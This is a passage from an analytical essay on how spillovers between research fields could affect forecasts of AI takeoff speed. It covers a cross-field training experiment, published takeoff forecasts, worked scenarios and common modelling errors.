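An experiment can test more directly whether combining distant ideas helps an AI system. *Discovery by Dreaming* (Zahn, Evans and Eagleman, July 2026) reports two attempts, which it compares to the way dreams mix unrelated memories.

In one experiment, researchers gave language models extra training on material that joined ideas from different subjects. They then compared each model's score on test questions with the score of a copy trained without this material. Another AI system judged the answers.

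| Model and training | Change in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, real pairings | +5.6 |
| Same model, random pairings | +1.7 |
| Same model, real pairings, half as much trainable capacity | +1.2 |
| Same model, real pairings, twice as much training | −0.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters, average of several runs | +2.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters, average of several runs | −4.3 |
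| Llama, 70 billion parameters | −0.7 |

The second row is a control with the same amount of training, so it suggests that about 3.9 points of the gain came from how the material was paired. The 8-billion-parameter model's score also rose by 14.5 points on school-level mathematics problems with known answers.

But the effect is fragile. It disappears with longer training and reverses with the Mistral model. The test on the largest model could have missed a change of up to about five points, so it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. About 2 points of the main result came from the model getting stuck in repetitive text less often. The gain was also smaller with a different AI judge, at 3.5 points instead of 5.6. All these models are far smaller or older than the best systems of late 2026.

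More importantly, the experiment shows that cross-field material can sometimes improve a small model's general performance, but not that the model finds new links between fields. A model can score better on these questions without discovering anything. One of them, for example, asks the model to respond to a message that says little more than "hi".

The other attempt was closer to Swanson's and Gwern's ideas. Zahn and colleagues stored scientific findings as short claims and asked a language model to look for shared mechanisms between fields such as pharmacology and materials science. The proposed links held up for all five real pairs of fields, but for at most one of five random pairs. With so few pairs, this is only borderline evidence. When the model searched for links between branches of cosmology, which share most of their theory and methods, it did almost no better than with random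 pairing.

Perhaps the most useful result is that the links are hard to judge. The researchers withdrew their headline accuracy figure because the AI judge accepted nearly every link, whichever method produced it. In a later check, a judge rated 46.7% of links between historically connected fields as genuine, but also 44.0% of links between supposedly unrelated fields. The rate fell to 8.9% only when the fields had almost nothing in common, such as medieval history and the motion of galaxies. An AI judge can therefore mistake a shared background for a new connection.

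Another problem is that when a language model "finds" a link that scientists made years ago, it may only be repeating it from its training data. Zahn and colleagues recommend testing whether a model with access only to findings from before a certain date can predict links that researchers discovered later.

### A test of AI's effect on cross-field links

A better test would combine that time limit with random assignment and a complete record of failures. It could work as follows:

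1. Specialists in about 20 fields submit problems they want solved, and the organisers publish the list before anyone starts.
2. The organisers choose an AI model whose training ended before a fixed date, and collect papers published after it.
3. They randomly assign each problem to one of three sets of papers. One set comes only from the problem's own field. Another includes papers from other fields that might be relevant. The last includes the same number of papers from fields with no plausible connection.
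4. For each set, the AI model works on some of the problems and people without AI work on others, with a fixed budget for each attempt.
5. Specialists check the answers by proof or experiment without knowing who produced them or which papers they had.

The unrelated papers act as a placebo. If they help as much as the relevant ones, the benefit comes from extra reading or more varied prompts, not from a link between fields.

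Suppose relevant papers from other fields raise the AI model's success rate from 5% to 8%, and people's from 5% to 6%. The papers then help AI by two percentage points more than they help people. Detecting the rise from 5% to 8% with the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% significance level) would take about 1,060 problems in each group. Detecting the two-point difference between AI and people would take about 4,400 in each group. The organisers could use fewer problems if they gave credit for partial progress, or if separate teams tried the same problem with different sets of papers.

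To estimate the spillover strength k, the organisers would also have to vary the amount of outside knowledge. If 20% more outside knowledge led to 4% more solved problems with AI and 2% more without it, k would be about 0.2 with AI and 0.1 without. The number of papers is only a rough measure of knowledge, but both groups would use the same measure, so the comparison would be more reliable than either estimate alone.

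A feedback loop between fields would take longer to detect. The organisers could follow the solved problems for at least four years, which is about how long Liu and Ma found it takes for the effect of upstream knowledge to halve. They would record whether researchers in the receiving field use each result, and whether those researchers' later work helps the field that supplied the idea. Mathematics would be the easiest place to start, since computers can check many of the proofs, but a high success rate there might not carry over to fields where every promising link needs an experiment.

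## Putting spillovers into a forecast of takeoff speed

No experiment has yet measured how much AI strengthens the links between fields, so a forecaster has to try a range of values and see how much the forecast changes. Most published forecasts of takeoff speed are little help with this because they cover only AI software, or only AI software and computer chips.

### Spillovers in existing forecasts

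In April 2025, a group of forecasters released AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. Its estimate of takeoff speed comes from *Takeoff Forecast* by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025). For each step towards superintelligence, they estimate how long people would take without AI's help, and then how many times faster AI would make software progress.

| Step | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI over the step | Time with AI |
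|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | About 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | About 2 months |

These are medians, and the ranges are very wide. The 80% interval around the 19-year median runs from 2.3 to 380 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies substantially on intuition. They also hold the computing power for training constant, so no gains feed back into software through chips or any other field.

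They allow for bottlenecks within software research. A superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only about five times faster, because experiments still take time to run. In reply to the weak-links objection, they argue that AI could also choose much better experiments, so research would need fewer of them. That is a fair point about software, but choosing better software experiments would not shorten the time needed to build a chip factory.

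In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model. The new model includes growth in computing power and focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In its median case, improvements in taste alone don't sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster.

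The model still leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, so Eli Lifland adjusts its results using his own judgement. He raises the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The 17-point rise is the closest thing to a published estimate of what the missing spillovers add, though it also accounts for a possible shift towards research that needs less computing power. Most of the increase comes in the second and third years, which makes sense if spillovers take time.

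Forethought's software-only analysis also holds computing power constant. It compares the growth of AI software with the growth in the number of researchers, and considers two obstacles: the shortage of computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each new model. Forethought thinks more efficient algorithms could ease both. But like most estimates of r, the one from this comparison includes any past help from other fields, so it is too high for a scenario in which only software speeds up.

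A Forethought note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, comes closest to a forecast that includes spillovers. It estimates the chance that each of three loops could sustain acceleration by itself. The estimates of the delays and the room for improvement come from the companion essay *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

| Loop | Returns to research, r | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Main delay | Room for improvement |
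|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1.2 | 50% | About 3 months to train a new model | About 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | About 4 | 65% | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | Years to build factories | About 10^5-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought's figure for chip technology starts from the r of 5. Forethought reduces it to 3 because thinking makes up only about 60% of the inputs, doubles it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, and then cuts it to 4 because progress will get harder.

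Forethought combines loops by adding their r values, so software at 0.7 and chip technology at 0.5 would accelerate together although neither would alone. This is the network condition described earlier, applied to the case where AI does all the work in each loop. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology added, and 90% with all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be 82.5% for two loops and 96.5% for three. Forethought's figures are lower because the same problem could weaken every loop, for example if extra intelligence contributes little to research.

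These percentages leave out direct flows of ideas from the rest of science, as well as regulation and other human obstacles. They also concern whether progress accelerates after full automation, not how soon. Cunningham and colleagues likewise leave modeling several research sectors to future work.

### A procedure in five steps

A forecaster can add the missing spillovers in this order:

1. **Choose the fields** and keep the same list throughout. Four are enough for a first attempt: AI software, chips, all other research, and production.
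2. **Set an automation share, f, for each field.** Use a range, since nobody measures f directly.
3. **Choose the returns to research.** Remove any past growth that came from other fields, and count only the part of research input that AI can replace.
4. **Add direct spillovers once.** With own-field returns, include all of them. With returns that already contain outside help, include only what exceeds the historical strength.
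5. **Apply the delays last.** The calculation without delays shows whether growth can keep accelerating, and the delays determine when.

### What current measurements say about automation shares

In the network model, f equals AI's share of spending on research labour if tasks can replace each other fairly easily (an elasticity of one) and a company divides its budget sensibly. A laboratory that spends $300 million on researchers and $100 million on running AI systems that do research would have an f of 25%. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and f could be calculated from those reports.

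The measurements available now cover things other than spillovers, such as whether AI can complete a research task. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, but GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve.

The success rate on such tasks can be lower than the share of the work that AI can automate. Suppose a project has five steps that take equal work, and AI does four of them well but fails at the fifth, which the result depends on. The project gains nothing from AI working alone, but a person who took over the fifth step could hand the other 80% of the work to AI. Such failures are better evidence that full automation hasn't arrived than they are of the extent of partial automation.

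Other tests measure how well AI systems choose what to work on. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking.

Such comparisons measure how well AI does one kind of task, not how much of the total work it does. If choosing experiments accounts for 10% of the cost of research labour, automating all of it adds only ten percentage points to f. But better choices can also raise the returns to research. If they let a laboratory learn as much from half the computing power, the effect would be similar to doubling its supply, which would ease the shortage that limits software research.

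Counting the improvements that AI agents find has a different problem, because the agents may find only the easy ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, we learn little from a full basket about who will pick the rest. Similarly, an agent might find nine of the first ten improvements to a program and none of the next ten.

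Anthropic's reported figures of 26% and 80% are a reasonable range to try for software research today. Full automation is a separate scenario, and its date is uncertain. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches its later date with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It also notes that changing one uncertain parameter in the larger model could move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

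There are no comparable figures for chip research. Forethought expects it to come after software because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another, the tasks are more varied, and many experiments happen in the physical world. It seems sensible to use much lower shares for chip research and to test how far they would have to rise to change the forecast.

### Delays

A feedback loop's delay can matter more than its strength. Suppose each pass through the loop produces 1.2 times the gain of the previous one. After ten years, the latest pass produces almost 1,500 times the original gain if each pass takes three months, but only about 2.5 times if each takes two years.

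#### Slow returns within a field

Even before counting manufacturing delays, the high returns to chip research take years to arrive. If β is 0.2 and chips improve by 35% a year, a permanent 1% increase in research effort makes chips about 0.3% better after one year, 1.5% better after five years and 5% better in the long run. Reaching half of the long-run gain takes ten years. For software that improves threefold a year with an r of 1, two-thirds of the gain arrives within the first year. A forecaster who enters the chip figure of 5 as an immediate effect will therefore greatly overestimate how much chip research can contribute to a fast takeoff. The lag shortens if chip progress speeds up.

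#### Ideas, experiments and factories

Ideas also take time to travel between fields, as the four-year half-life in the patent data suggests. AI may shorten that lag, but physical experiments are harder to speed up. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can test many changes to software quickly, while work in fields such as biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. Even in AI research, a large training run can take three months or more. Developers can sometimes avoid this wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but it isn't clear how much progress they can make that way.

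Chip production adds a further delay. Factories have to adopt a better design and then make enough chips to noticeably increase the world's supply. Even if AI automates software and chip research on the same day, software will go through several rounds of improvement before the first better chips arrive.

#### The cost of checking results

The economist Christian Catalini argues in *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity* that checking ideas will replace finding them as the main constraint. AI has its greatest advantage over people in combining ideas from distant fields, but these combinations are also often the hardest to check, because no discipline has a ready test for them.

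Suppose 1% of the links AI proposes between fields are useful and a laboratory can test 100 a year. It will find about one useful link a year, whether AI proposes a thousand or a million. Only better ranking or cheaper tests would raise the rate. Spillovers should therefore speed up first among mathematics, software and other fields where computers can check results. Catalini mentions that accurate simulations could get around this limit by replacing physical tests. The argument is plausible but isn't backed by measurements, so a forecaster should try a range of checking times.

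#### Research that cannot run in parallel

Trammell's objection to a constant λ is that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on a separate technology for dividing up, coordinating and combining their work. Tools that let teams of AI agents share a project are an example. There are three possibilities:

- **It improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows.** The usual forecast stands.
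- **It improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology that researchers are working on.** Progress still explodes, but later.
- **It improves only fast enough for steady exponential growth.** Automation raises the growth rate once, and the acceleration then ends.

Two things limit parallel work. Some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra chips don't shorten that sequence. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. AI systems have advantages in coordinating, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they write. Trammell expects this to produce a large but limited one-time improvement.

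Nobody knows which of the three cases applies to AI research. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when adding agents stops helping and whether better coordination tools move that point. Until someone runs this experiment, software forecasts should include a version in which the limit applies.

### Three worked scenarios

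The next calculation applies the five steps, starting on the day AI can do all software research. The numbers are illustrative, but most come from estimates discussed earlier.

- **Software** improves threefold a year at the start. Its measured r is 1, but a fifth of its past growth came from other fields' ideas, so its own r is 0.8.
- **Chips** improve by 35% a year at the start. Their measured r is 5. AI can replace 60% of the inputs and a fifth of past growth came from elsewhere, which leaves 2.4.
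- **Delays** are two years for better chips, three years for additional chip factories and four years for ideas from other fields. Better software is available at once.
- **Automation** covers all of software research in every scenario. In the software-only scenario, other fields continue at their old pace. In the second, AI also does 12% of chip research. In the broad scenario, it does 12% of the work everywhere else too.

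With λ at one, the pace of software progress, g, changes at the rate

c + e − 0.25g

where c is the growth rate of computing power and e is the yearly gain in research productivity from other fields' ideas. The last term is negative because better software adds g to the growth of AI labour, while diminishing returns subtract 1.25g. At the start, g is 1.1 (the continuous rate for threefold growth), c is 0.35 and e is 0.275, so the pace begins to rise at 35% a year.

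Halving or doubling spillovers means halving or doubling both the flow of outside ideas and the 12% share, because that share determines how much an improvement in AI helps other fields. The feedback column is the sum of the gains that return through the supply of AI labour for each 1% increase in that supply. If the sum is above one, growth can keep accelerating by itself.

| Scenario | Spillovers | Feedback | Can acceleration sustain itself? | Pace after 3 years (start = 1) | Pace after 5 years |
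|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Halved | 0.80 | No | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Software only | As stated | 0.80 | No | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Software only | Doubled | 0.80 | No | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Software and chips | Halved | 0.94 | No | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Software and chips | As stated | 1.09 | Yes | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Software and chips | Doubled | 1.38 | Yes | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Broad automation | Halved | 1.04 | Yes | 1.5 | 2.0 |
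| Broad automation | As stated | 1.27 | Yes | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Broad automation | Doubled | 1.74 | Yes | 2.9 | 6.9 |

If AI automates software alone, progress speeds up for a while and then levels off at 2.3 times the starting pace. Halving spillovers lowers the ceiling to 1.8 and doubling them raises it to 3.3, but neither starts a lasting acceleration. The temporary speed-up depends on chips continuing to improve at their old rate. If computing power stayed constant, as in *Takeoff Forecast*, software progress wouldn't speed up at all with these numbers.

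Adding chip research makes a lasting acceleration possible, and the strength of spillovers determines whether it happens. AI has to do more than about 8% of chip research to pass the threshold, so halving its share from 12% to 6% prevents the acceleration. But passing the threshold hardly changes the pace over the next few years. After five years, the pace is 2.4 times its starting value with automated chip research and 2.2 times without it.

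Broad automation keeps the feedback above one even if spillovers are only half as strong. But it makes little difference in the first three years because the additional chip factories and ideas haven't arrived yet. Without any delays, the pace in the central case would be almost six times its starting value after three years, instead of 1.9 times. With the delays, the central case resembles what Forethought calls the gradual scenario, in which long delays keep progress near its recent pace at first, but it eventually accelerates very fast.

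#### How much the assumptions matter

The returns to software research matter most. If the measured r were 1.5 instead of 1, software's own r would be 1.2, and software would accelerate without spillovers from other fields. The software-only model would reach infinity after 2.6 years. Halving spillovers would delay this to 2.8 years and doubling them would bring it forward to 2.2, so their only important effect would be to change the date by a few months.

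In the table, doubling spillovers means that AI makes the links between fields stronger from now on. But a forecaster might instead learn that the links had always been stronger, and that other fields had supplied two-fifths of past software progress instead of one-fifth. Software's own r would then be 0.6, and the ceiling in the software-only scenario would fall from 2.3 to 1.5 times the starting pace. If other fields had supplied only a tenth, the ceiling would rise to 3.9 times. Stronger past spillovers lower the ceiling because they mean that software depended more on fields that aren't speeding up in this scenario.

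The scenarios with automation outside software are probably too optimistic. In the broad one, AI would add about 17 percentage points to annual economic growth from the start, while Moll and Imas think total growth of 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. The scenarios are this optimistic because they assume AI labour can make up for scarce human labour without limit. If tasks had to occur in fixed proportions, chip research would speed up by at most 14% even if AI did 12% of it instantly. The results would then be close to those for software alone, unless AI kept taking over more tasks.

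A limit on parallel research has a similar effect. Suppose coordination tools allow ten times as many AI researchers to work usefully each year. In the central case of broad automation, the AI workforce outgrows this limit after about four years. After five years, software progress is then 1.9 times as fast as at the start instead of 3.2 times, however many chips the factories produce.

### Common errors and how to notice them

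Most mistakes in these calculations leave visible signs.

| Error | How it shows up |
|---|---|
| Using returns that include past spillovers and then adding the spillovers again | The model shows an explosion in the twentieth century when run on past research effort |
| Changing the list of fields partway through | Merging two fields changes the forecast for total progress |
| Using a benchmark score as f | The automation share jumps when a new model comes out, although laboratories still divide their spending in the same way |
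| Treating long-run returns as immediate | A small increase in chip research produces large improvements in the first year |
| Leaving out delays | New chips affect progress before any factory could have made them |
| Treating the loops as independent | The chance that at least one loop works comes out close to certainty |
| Letting AI labour replace every other input | Economic growth is already far above its actual rate in the model's first year |

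Another common error is to treat a conditional probability as unconditional. Forethought's 50% estimate for a software acceleration applies only once AI does all the work, and only if people don't slow it down. A forecaster who gives full automation by 2030 a 60% chance should therefore put the chance of a software acceleration starting by then at 30% at most (60% × 50%).

### Observations that should change the forecast

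Evidence about when automation will arrive is different from evidence about what happens afterwards. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI agents were improving faster at coding. Kokotajlo made only minor changes to his takeoff assumptions. That was reasonable, because better coding is evidence that takeoff may start sooner but little evidence about whether gains will return through other fields.

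Several other observations would be more informative about takeoff:

- **Software progress without more computing power.** If a company's software kept improving faster and faster while its chips and staff stayed constant, software's own r would probably be above one. Spillovers would then matter mainly for timing.
- **AI's share of research spending at chip companies.** With the numbers above, a rise from 5% to 10% would matter more for whether acceleration lasts than the same rise almost anywhere else. It would take at least a few years to affect the pace.
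- **The time from a chip design to large-scale use.** A fall from two years to one would bring the effects of chip research forward without changing whether the loop can sustain itself.
- **Larger teams of AI agents.** If ten times as many agents solve a fixed research problem only slightly faster, and better coordination tools don't help, the forecaster should lower the chance of a fast takeoff even if every measure of individual ability is rising.
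- **Cheaper tests outside computing.** Simulations that reliably replaced some laboratory experiments would shorten several loops at once, and would make AI's proposals in distant fields more valuable.
- **Gains that return to AI.** A drug found with AI's help shows that the tool is useful in medicine. A new material that leads to better chips is evidence of a loop, and the forecaster should give it more weight.

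A rise in the rate of useful results across a fixed list of fields should change these estimates much more than a single discovery, however impressive. This is especially true if researchers also record how long each result took to reach the next field.
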